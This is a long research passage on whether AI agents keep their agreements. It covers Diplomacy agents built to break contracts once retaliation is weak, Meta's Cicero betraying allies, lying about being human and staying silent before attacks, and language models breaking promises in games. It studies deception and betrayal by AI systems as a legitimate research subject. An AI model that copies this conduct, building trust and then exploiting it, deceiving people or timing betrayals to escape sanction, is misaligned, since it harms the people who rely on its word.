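Without promises to check, it is hard to tell whether Diplodocus betrayed Zijlstra or changed its plans. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents formal contracts. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether Diplomacy agents keep their word when breaking it would help them win.

### How the agents made agreements

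Kramár and colleagues started with the no-press agents of Anthony and colleagues, which were trained to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. They froze the policy and value networks and wrote the algorithms for making, keeping and breaking agreements by hand.

Each contract covers only the coming turn. The researchers tested two protocols for agreeing on contracts. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is Peace, the non-aggression contract described at the start of the report. It takes effect between two agents if both propose it, and an agent can be at peace with several others at once.

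Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes the orders of every unit on both sides. Each agent can offer one contract to each of the other players, then picks one from all those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so an agent has at most one partner per turn. An agent that makes greedy offers will probably lose its partner to another player.

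An agent decides whether to propose peace by simulating the coming turn many times, with and without the contract. In the simulations with the contract, it sets the probability of each forbidden order to zero and scales up the rest. It proposes peace if its own average chance of winning is higher with the contract. It doesn't need to consider the other side's interests, because the other side makes its own calculation.

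Contracts that fix every order are harder to agree on, since the two sides may prefer different ones. The agents rank them with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory for dividing the gains from a deal. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two sides' chances of winning under a contract, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it, the best contract is the one with the largest value of

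$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0)$$

among contracts that benefit both. Suppose that without a deal, France would win 15% of the time and Germany 10%.

| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Product of gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 12% | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| B | 20% | 16% | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| C | 30% | 9% | Excluded, because Germany loses |

France would offer B, although A is better for France. Each side's chances without this deal also depend on the deals it could make with other players. If Germany could reach 14% through a contract with Russia, it would reject A, and its gain from B would shrink to 2 percentage points. The algorithm estimates these alternatives by simulating the bargaining between all pairs of players.

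When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times under Mutual Proposal. Both kinds of agent used the same networks, so the difference came from the contracts. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If six negotiators each won 2.49 times as often as one silent agent, and every game had a winner, each negotiator would win about 15.6% of games and the silent agent 6.3%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so each negotiator would gain a little and the silent agent would lose more than half its wins.

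### Breaking the contracts

Kramár and colleagues next built agents that could break their contracts. Their Simple Deviators negotiate normally, then choose orders as if they had never accepted a contract. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe this as "forgetting" the agreement.

Conditional Deviators take advantage of their partner's honesty. For example, if France knows that Germany will respect a Peace contract, it can attack Germany with the armies it would otherwise need to defend its own border. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will comply, then compares the best orders it can find with the best orders that the contract allows. If breaking the contract gives even a slightly higher chance of winning, the agent breaks it.

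Both types of deviator beat the Baseline Negotiators, which always keep their agreements, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators. If a single deviator played against six Baseline Negotiators and won three times as often as each of them, it would win a third of the games and each of them would win about 11%.

Some of this advantage comes from facing opponents that can't adapt. A Baseline Negotiator will sign a new contract with an agent that broke the last one a turn earlier. Even without contracts, the frozen no-press agents were easy to exploit. Anthony and colleagues found that the strongest exploiters, which could simulate their opponents' policy, won 48% of games against these agents.

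The two protocols also define deviation differently. Breaking a Peace contract is always a hostile act, and therefore a betrayal. Under Propose-Choose, an agent breaks its contract if any of its units does something other than the agreed action, even if the change harms nobody.

### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with an agent that has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the deviator lose. For the rest of the game, a Sanctioning Agent i whose partner j broke a contract chooses the orders with the highest value of

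$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning, and α sets how much the Sanctioning Agent cares about hurting the deviator. With α = 0 it would not retaliate at all. The experiments used α = 1, which gives equal weight to both aims.

Suppose a Sanctioning Agent can attack either a weak neighbour or the deviator.

| Orders | Own chance of winning | Deviator's chance | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 |
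|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the weak neighbour | 20% | 30% | 20 | −10 |
| Attack the deviator | 17% | 20% | 17 | −3 |

The Sanctioning Agent attacks the deviator, as it would with any α above 0.3, whereas an agent that only maximized its own chance of winning would attack the neighbour. Attacking the deviator lowers the Sanctioning Agent's chance of winning by 3 percentage points and the deviator's by 10. Because the seven players' chances add up to 100%, the other five gain a total of 13 points without doing anything.

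The defences worked well against Conditional Deviators. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Binary Negotiators also reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but deviators could still keep an advantage when the game had few Binary Negotiators. Neither defence puts an agent at a disadvantage among agents that comply, because both types behave like Baseline Negotiators until someone breaks a contract with them.

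Conditional Deviators were easy to punish because they couldn't predict the punishment. They looked one turn ahead and relied on the value network for everything after that, but the network had been trained on games without contracts or sanctions. They therefore broke contracts early for small gains and turned other players against them for the rest of the game.

### Waiting until retaliation is weak

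Kramár and colleagues then built the Learned Deviator, which can choose its moment. It keeps every contract until a turn when two conditions hold, then becomes a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. The immediate gain from breaking the contract, φ, must be above one threshold, and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate, ψ, must be below another. The gain is the difference in estimated chance of winning between the agent's best orders and its best permitted orders. The measure of retaliation is

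$$\psi = \min(V_j,\; 1 - V_i - V_j)$$

where i is the deviator and j is the strongest of its contract partners, with both chances estimated for the position after the deviation. The table shows how it works in three invented positions.

| Deviator's chance | Strongest partner's chance | Everyone else's chance | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 55% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

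In the top row, the partner is too weak to do much harm. In the middle row, the partner is strong, but it is the deviator's only serious rival and would probably attack anyway, so provoking it makes little difference. In the bottom row, the partner could do real damage and would have other rivals to deal with if it weren't provoked.

The researchers chose the thresholds by grid search. They played over 40,000 games with each combination against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the combination that won most often.

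| Result for the best thresholds | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a deviation | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent, all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Neither threshold refers to the turn number, so the search itself produced the late timing. This timing fits the earlier argument that patience sustains cooperation only while the victim can still retaliate. The designers chose which two features of the position the agent could consider, but they allowed thresholds that would have made it strike early.

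The Learned Deviator's advantage across all games is a better measure of what betrayal gains than the 53% figure, because the agent waits for positions where retaliation would be weak, and in many of these it was probably winning already. The advantage is only 1.7%, which means that the Learned Deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. If each game counts as a simple win or loss, the margin of error on that advantage over 40,000 games is almost three percentage points. Unless the researchers played many more games with the best thresholds, it is safer to conclude that the Learned Deviator did about as well as the Sanctioning Agents.

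The share of contracts kept can also make an agent look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose an agent signs one contract per turn over five games of 100 turns each. If it breaks a single contract, it still keeps 99.8% of them, but that breach might decide a game. An ally would want to know how often the agent keeps contracts when it has a lot to gain by breaking them.

### What the agents learned and what the designers built

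The networks learned to play Diplomacy without contracts, and the researchers then programmed some agents to deviate from agreements. The Learned Deviator learned only when to start deviating in order to win, and even that came from a search over two numbers. These experiments therefore don't show that reinforcement learning taught agents to break promises.

In the experiments, breaking contracts with trusting partners raised an agent's chance of winning, so training on outcomes would reinforce the behaviour if an agent tried it. Anthony and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that future agents might learn to establish trust and then exploit it.

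The Learned Deviator's honesty depended just as much on its circumstances. Its objective gave no weight to keeping promises, and it complied because Sanctioning Agents punished violations. If the researchers had tuned the same agent against Baseline Negotiators, the search would presumably have picked thresholds that let it break contracts almost immediately, since Conditional Deviators did so well against those agents. Its 99.8% compliance rate with opponents that retaliate is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a partner that can't.

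The threat of sanctions may not last either. Retaliating lowers an agent's own chance of winning, while bystanders benefit without retaliating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues examined what would happen if Sanctioning Agents could start to deviate or stop punishing. They found the population was only near an equilibrium, so an agent could still gain a little by changing its behaviour. Bachrach and Kramár say this could gradually erode cooperation, and suggest that agents may need to play repeated games with the same opponents or have a reputation system.

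Sanctions also work only on an agent that cares about what it stands to lose. In a simulated society of language-model agents described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. In Diplomacy, by contrast, sanctions reduce the deviator's chance of winning, which is its only objective.

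### Agents that learn to honour or break agreements

In later work, agents learn whether to comply through reinforcement learning. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) trained four identical agents to play countries from 2016 to 2085. Each country bears the cost of its own emissions cuts, while all four share the benefit. Each year, the agents propose deals on methane cuts, accept or reject each other's proposals, and then choose what to do. An agent that falls short of its commitment incurs a fixed penalty. The table shows results from three training runs at each penalty level, with effort measured from 0 to 1.

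| Penalty | Commitments broken | Highest average effort an agent committed to | Total reward of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | −89.50 to −88.15 |
| Low | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.68 | −85.86 to −85.10 |
| Medium | None | 0.83 | −85.57 to −85.25 |
| High | None | 0.32 | −88.53 to −85.71 |

Under the low penalty, the agents learned by trial and error to break between 7% and 22% of their commitments, presumably when keeping them would have lost more reward than the penalty. Because nobody programmed them to deviate, this is better evidence than the Diplomacy experiments that training on outcomes can produce broken agreements. The high penalty also produced perfect compliance, but partly because the agents stopped promising much, which a count of broken promises would not show.

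The penalty in this game is easier to maintain than sanctions in Diplomacy because the environment imposes it automatically. No agent has to give anything up to punish another, and the penalty stays the same however weak the victim becomes. The experiment is also small, uses identical countries, and is presented as a proof of concept.

Another approach is to make agreements impossible to break and let agents learn which ones to enter. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent first announces a proposed action. Every agent then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If they all commit, the environment carries out the plan. If any agent refuses, they can all act freely.

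This changes the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 and a lone defector earned 5. Suppose both players propose to cooperate, commit only if the other has proposed the same, and defect if either refuses to commit. If one player proposes to defect instead, the other refuses to commit, so both defect and earn 1 each. A player that refuses to commit also earns 1. Neither player can get the 5 by deviating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium even in a single round, without patience or retaliation.

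Kramár and colleagues' negotiators looked for contracts that were good for both sides, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained agents in this kind of game to maximise only their own returns. Each of Zhu's agents was trained to account for how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit, much as LOLA accounts for an opponent's learning. These agents earned more than independently trained ones in several social dilemmas, which is evidence that selfish agents can learn to sign good agreements. It doesn't show that they would honour them voluntarily, because they couldn't break a plan once everyone had committed.

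Enforcement also increases cooperation among language models that have not been trained for the game. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. With no mechanism to support cooperation, they averaged 7% on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). Contracts that transferred points between players raised the average to 80%.

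The same experiment tested both of Bachrach and Kramár's suggestions. Repeated play with the same partner reached 59%, but reputation reached only 23% to 32%, depending on how much of other players' histories the models could see. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, at least when players have enough information and expect enough future rounds. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect, so players may still fail to cooperate under any of these mechanisms.

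In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models write their own contracts in a trading game where the models otherwise broke some of their promises. When a program enforced the contracts automatically, the pairs' average score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The weaker player received most of the benefit.

### Can agents learn to punish?

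Kramár and colleagues built retaliation into their Sanctioning Agents, but agents that have to learn to retaliate may not manage it. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices in a market with one rival. Both sellers profit if they keep prices high, but each can take customers from the other by undercutting. A scripted rival cheated in about half of all periods unless the agent responded with a price war. The price war cost the agent money but stopped the cheating for ten periods.

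In nine training runs, the main model learned to match its rival's price cuts but never to start a price war, although doing so would have benefited it. It chose a price war only 5 to 23 times per run in about 40,000 replies to cheating, so training had little to reinforce. When the researchers replaced one reply in ten with a price war, the model learned the tactic in all four runs. In three of them, it used the tactic only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it.

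Much simpler learners that tried every price discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount, they discovered it in only one of 50 runs. Larger models or longer training might also lead to the price war, but these results suggest that agents can fail to learn costly punishment even when it would benefit them.

Learning to avoid punishment was easier. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high. When Tran and Yu paired this model with a copy of itself, both charged high prices. But when the researchers forced one copy to cut its price by 10%, the other didn't respond and the cut was profitable, so nothing deterred either copy from cheating.

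## Did Cicero, which was built to be honest, betray its allies?

Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta announced in 2022, negotiates in English, whereas Kramár and colleagues' agents could only exchange formal contracts. Cicero's designers tried to make its messages match its plans, but it still attacked players with whom it had agreements, so it betrayed allies in the sense used here. People disagree about whether it also lied to them, and the answer depends on how Cicero turned its plans into messages.

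### From plan to message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe the design in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022). Cicero has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. An "intent" connects the two. It lists the orders that Cicero plans to give and the orders it would like the recipient of the message to give. To write a message, Cicero goes through these steps:

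1. A model trained on human games reads the board and the conversations so far, and predicts each player's orders.
2. The planner shifts these predictions towards orders that would serve each player better, using human-regularised methods like those in Diplodocus. It then picks the best orders for Cicero in response.
3. Those orders become Cicero's half of the intent. For the recipient's half, Cicero takes the orders that the recipient might plausibly give and picks the ones that help Cicero most.
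4. The language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
5. Filters discard some of the candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest.

Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays its latest plan.

Most of these parts learned from people.

| Part of Cicero | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| Language model that writes messages | Internet text, then about 12.9 million messages from human Diplomacy games |
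| Model that predicts orders from conversations | Human games |
| Model that estimates the value of a position | RL in self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play |
| Model that decides whether to write to a player | Human games, with some handwritten rules added |
| Filters for nonsense | Human messages and deliberately corrupted ones |

The self-play games included no conversations, so RL never rewarded Cicero for anything it wrote. RL did make Cicero a better player. In the supplement to the same paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report that Cicero scored 32.0% against six agents that imitated people, compared with 25.8% when its value model had learned only from human games.

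To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers trained another model to label each human message with the orders it implied. A liar's orders don't match the message, so the researchers excluded from the labelling model's training data the 5% of turns they estimated were most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". Park and colleagues cite this "truthful" subset as part of Meta's effort to train Cicero to be honest. But the language model still learned from the human lies. The labels mostly paired each lie with the orders it promised, so the language model learned to promise support when its intent contained that support.

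Two of the filters are important for Cicero's honesty. One drops messages that make Cicero's planned orders look less likely, usually because they contradict the plan. The other, the value filter, predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and how well Cicero's planned orders would then do. If the predicted results differ enough, it discards the three worst messages. When Cicero plans an attack, a message that reveals it will score badly, while a friendly message that reveals nothing may score well.

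### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta did not tell them they were playing an AI until the experiment ended. In Meta's earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

Cicero averaged 25.8% under sum-of-squares scoring, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Every game ended after the 1908 game year, so a player could betray an ally on the last turn without risking retaliation.

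### How much did a promise weigh?

When Cicero chooses its own orders, it picks the orders a with the highest value of

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score from the orders a, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose those orders after the same conversation. Breaking a promise usually lowers τ, because most people keep most of their promises, but λ was only 0.003.

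Suppose that Cicero has promised to support Italy, and that people in its position would support Italy 60% of the time and attack it 2% of the time. The difference between the two options in the second term is

$$0.003 \times \log\frac{0.60}{0.02} \approx 0.01$$

Cicero will attack if doing so raises its expected score by more than about one percentage point; an average player scores 14.3%. According to Brown and colleagues, when several actions have similar values, Cicero favors those consistent with what it has said in its conversations.

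The planner also couldn't properly account for the trust that Cicero would lose by breaking a promise. The value model had no access to conversations, so it couldn't distinguish an attack on a player to whom Cicero had promised peace from the same attack on anyone else. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game.

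Cicero's messages were supposed to match its plan when it sent them, but nothing required it to keep that plan or to tell anyone when the plan changed.

Some of Meta's public claims about Cicero's honesty went further than others. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero may change its mind and not do what it has discussed, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who had joined the project, added that Cicero "lied" only by accident. He said it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

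These answers came before Park and colleagues published their criticism in 2023. After reading the transcripts of Cicero's games, they accused it of premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies. Their examples involve different kinds of dishonesty, and Meta's explanation covers some better than others.

### The North Sea

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if another country moved in there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the attack before it reassured England.

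If Cicero was still planning the attack when it wrote to England, it made a false statement of its present intent, which the design was supposed to prevent. The filter for contradictions wasn't reliable enough to rule this out. In five games by an early version of Cicero, annotators found that 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the intent behind them, and the filter caught 65% of these. That leaves about 7 in 1,000 messages. Meta AI reports 130 messages per game for the league, so at that rate roughly one contradictory message per game would get through. A conditional promise is probably even harder to check, because an intent is a list of orders and can't include conditions.

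Meta's explanation would require Cicero to have dropped the German plan, sincerely promised to help England, and then gone back to the German plan. This is less far-fetched for Cicero than it would be for a person. To reply quickly enough in five-minute turns, Cicero used a separate machine for each conversation, and these machines planned independently. The machine that wrote to England may have settled on a different plan from the machine that wrote to Germany.

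The transcript doesn't show which of these happened, because it doesn't include Cicero's intents. The result for England was the same either way. Park and colleagues' definition of deception depends on systematically causing false beliefs, not on what happens inside the system, so an agent that reverses its plans every few minutes could meet it without ever contradicting its current plan. But "premeditated" implies a stable plan to deceive, and the transcript is weaker evidence for that.

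### Broken agreements

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area between them free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, it played Austria, agreed not to attack Russia, and then attacked. Cicero seems to have made these promises sincerely and abandoned them later. Breaking them was still betrayal, because Cicero turned on its partners. One would expect this from an agent that replans constantly and gives its promises so little weight.

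When Russia's player asked for an explanation, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then attack Cicero, which would make Cicero's own attack preemptive. This reply is poor evidence of Cicero's reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues note that intents gave Cicero little control over how it explained its actions, so the language model may have written what a human player would say after a betrayal. Meta released Cicero's code, so researchers could rerun the position and check whether the planner had predicted a Russian attack.

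Cicero's clearest lie was unrelated to strategy. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The design didn't check such statements against any facts, because intents contain only orders. Brown and colleagues say the language model was known to invent personal details, having learned from players who chat about their lives. They had tried to reduce this by blocking about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". The language model therefore copied this lie from people, at least in style, and neither RL nor the planner helped choose it.

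### Silence before an attack

Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that it could mislead players without stating a false plan. It stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something they would resent. It sometimes did the same when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested a plan that was worse for Cicero.

According to Zijlstra, the language model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the value filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero. This doesn't quite fit the supplement, in which the filter discards only three of eight candidates. The other filters may have removed the rest. The model that decides whether to write to a player may also have contributed to Cicero's silence, because it learned from human games, and people may go quiet before they attack too.

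Whichever part was responsible, Cicero didn't learn to stay silent by being rewarded for it. The designers had built a filter to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to its enemies, and the filter also stopped it from warning its allies. An ally who has heard nothing new will probably assume the last agreement still holds.

If Cicero was still working with the player, it would often open the next round of talks by saying it hadn't seen their message in time, sometimes adding that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Since Cicero replans whenever a message arrives, this was probably false in most cases. Zijlstra recalls that the excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. The player would often forgive the move as a mistake, and Cicero kept both its gains and its ally.

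Zijlstra also gives a strategic reason for making Cicero honest. Each lie makes the other player less likely to trust you, so lying works only if you do it sparingly. The team similarly said on Reddit that the best players rarely lie because it destroys the trust they have built. But the designers built in Cicero's preference for honest messages, because its planner couldn't account for the future harm of a lie. Cicero's record therefore shows that a mostly honest agent can win, but leaves open whether training an agent to win makes it honest.

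### Compared with human players

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which can't show how often Cicero deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this in 24 new games. Two to four humans played in each, with copies of Cicero in the other places. The humans knew that some of their opponents were AI. They recorded their planned moves before negotiating, and labelled the messages they sent and received as truthful or not. Cicero won 20 of the games.

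The parser described earlier identified the broken commitments in the table. An attempt at persuasion counts as successful if the recipient makes a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
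| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on persuasion is fairly strong, because people and Cicero tried to persuade others in about the same share of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often.

The evidence on deception is weaker, partly because Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per player, and many of them contained no promise. Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per player per game, and people broke about 1.4. Neither the per-message nor the per-player count shows what share of its promises each side broke, which an ally would want to know.

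The parser also makes many mistakes. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, only 20 of the 39 it had flagged were actually deceptive, and it had missed another 8. It can't detect a false offer of alliance that doesn't mention specific moves, which is a common human lie. These figures are good evidence that Cicero wasn't far more treacherous than people, but they aren't enough to show that it was more honest.

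The players trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were bad at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in the 2,276 messages between people. They had also become good at recognising Cicero by the end of a game, so some of their suspicion may have been a response to playing a machine.

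People lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273) as deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other people (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

Cicero also cooperated less well than people did. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' survey, players disagreed with the statement "I was able to make plans with the AIs" in 52% of responses, and with the same statement about other players in 31%. In the original league, Brown and colleagues found that Cicero supported other players more effectively and with better coordination than a no-press agent did, but that pairs of human players still coordinated better.

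### Did deception help Cicero win?

Cicero didn't generally need deception to win, although Park and colleagues may be right that repeated deception helped it win the North Sea game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. A copy that could negotiate about moves gained only 0.2 more supply centres than one that sent random messages from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. A copy playing France gained 2.8 more than one playing Russia.

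The result may not hold in games with people, because Cicero responds to messages less than people do. Brown and colleagues found that writing more to a Cicero agent barely changed the outcome, whereas silent agents did poorly against agents that imitated human players. A better test would have people play against Cicero with and without its value filter, which withholds damaging messages. If Cicero scored lower without the filter, concealment would account for some of its success.

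### Using Cicero to detect deception

Cicero's value model can also help people spot a deceptive offer. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to calculate whether a proposal is too good to be true. Suppose that one player asks another to give the orders x′ and promises to give the orders y′ in return. The recipient had planned x, and the sender might really play y. If R is the recipient's expected score and S is the sender's, the three warning signs are

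$$\text{Bait} = R(x', y') - R(x, y')$$

$$\text{Switch} = R(x', y') - R(x', y)$$

$$\text{Edge} = S(x', y) - S(x, y)$$

Suppose Austria asks Italy to move an army away from their border and promises support elsewhere. Bait is what Italy, the potential victim, expects to gain by accepting if Austria is honest. Switch is what Italy loses if Austria breaks the promise. Edge is what Austria, as the deceiver, gains from Italy's trust.

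| Italy's choice | Austria's choice | Italy's expected score | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own plan | Keeps the promise | 14% | Not needed |
| Accepts the offer | Keeps the promise | 18% | Not needed |
| Accepts the offer | Attacks | 9% | 17% |
| Keeps its own plan | Attacks | Not needed | 12% |

The bait is 4 percentage points, the switch is 9 and the edge is 5, so Italy has good reason to be suspicious.

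The researchers trained a classifier on these three numbers and the text of the message, then tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. The classifier caught 19 of the 80 lies (24%) and raised one false alarm. Most of the lies it missed contained no specific proposal that the parser could extract. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1, a general language model, the position and the sender's predicted orders. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all the messages. On a larger set of games from Meta, which included some of Cicero's, reviewers agreed with about 73% of the classifier's warnings.

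The method identifies offers that would be profitable to break, but honest players sometimes make such offers too. In the single false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Researchers can check Cicero's own messages more directly, because Cicero computes an intent for each one, and Wongkamjan and colleagues logged intents in their 2024 games. Comparing each promise with its intent and the final orders would distinguish promises that were false when Cicero made them from those it later abandoned.

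## Do language models betray allies, and does training on outcomes make them less honest?

Cicero's RL training never rewarded its messages, so evidence on whether RL makes agents less honest has to come from other language models. Developers train general-purpose models like Claude and GPT with RL on tasks such as coding, and researchers test them in games with a prompt that sets the goal. If such a model breaks a promise, the cause could be the prompt, the human text it learned from, or the RL. As with the earlier agents, comparing versions of a model with more and less RL would help separate these causes.

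### Promises in Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that describes a Diplomacy position in text, so a language model can negotiate and give orders without any training on the game. They tracked the promises made by four models, each playing France in eight games.

One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted the promises into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared the promise with France's next orders. It counted the promise as broken if the orders violated it directly or indirectly, or if France failed to act.

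| Promises broken | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Not to interfere | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| To join an attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand strategic costs, because they mostly break the promises that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires the right order for the right unit. With the basic prompt, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders were for units to hold. The game also rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and Duffy and colleagues note in the 2025 preprint that support orders were often among them.

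Models also fail to carry out plans that they haven't promised to anyone. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had newer models play the strategy game Civilization VI and write their plans in a diary. Each plan earned a full point if the model carried it out within ten turns and half a point for partial success. The models scored between 48% and 66%. Some of the unfulfilled plans were innocent, such as founding a second city. The games and models differ, but many of the broken promises in Diplomacy could likewise be oversights or changes of plan.

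The first row of the table is therefore the best evidence of betrayal, since attacking after promising not to is a hostile act. Kimi K2 broke almost half of its promises not to attack, and Gemini broke less than a fifth. Across all types of promise, Kimi K2 broke 51.2% and Gemini 35.2%. Kimi K2 promised joint attacks more often, but this explains little of the difference. If Kimi K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises and still broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 48% overall.

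These figures depend heavily on the judge. To check it, the researchers had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three settings of randomness. The labels agreed 84% of the time, with a κ of 0.5. The κ statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from chance. The two figures imply that chance would produce 68% agreement, so the judge achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. These figures also measure GPT-4o's agreement with itself, not with people. The rates can't be compared with Cicero's, because Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments as a share of all messages, not of promises.

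Changing the prompt altered the models' aggression without any training. One version said that holds had a "0% WIN RATE" and called the player's units conquistadors. With this prompt, Mistral Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and another small model, Devstral Small, won nine games out of ten instead of three. Researchers testing whether a model is inclined to attack therefore need to report results under more than one prompt. Counting broken promises under each prompt would also show whether a demand for victory makes models less reliable allies.

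Alliances may restrain some models. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same when players could negotiate, but o3 scored clearly higher when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues think o3's good relationships may have made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. The scores aren't enough to confirm this, since Kimi K2 may have gained more from negotiating than o3 did.

### Newer models in other games

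*When Agents Lie* (2026) gives better evidence that models sometimes plan to break commitments. It tested three models in six repeated games in which they announced a move before choosing one. Each model broke almost none of its commitments in some games and almost all in others. When a model broke a commitment, its private plan usually described the deviation in advance.

A broken commitment didn't always hurt anyone, though. In one game, five copies of Llama kept announcing an expensive option and then choosing a cheap one, and each earned 3 points per round. Copies of GPT that all chose the expensive option earned 2 each. Counting broken commitments would make the Llama group look treacherous, although its members earned more.

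To distinguish lies from oversights, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had a judge rate models' reasoning in 20,428 cases where they acted against their public announcements. The scale ran from reasoning that ignored the announcement, rated lowest, to reasoning that treated breaking it as strategy. Models were also inconsistent in the nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, where their actions matched their declared intentions about 70% of the time.

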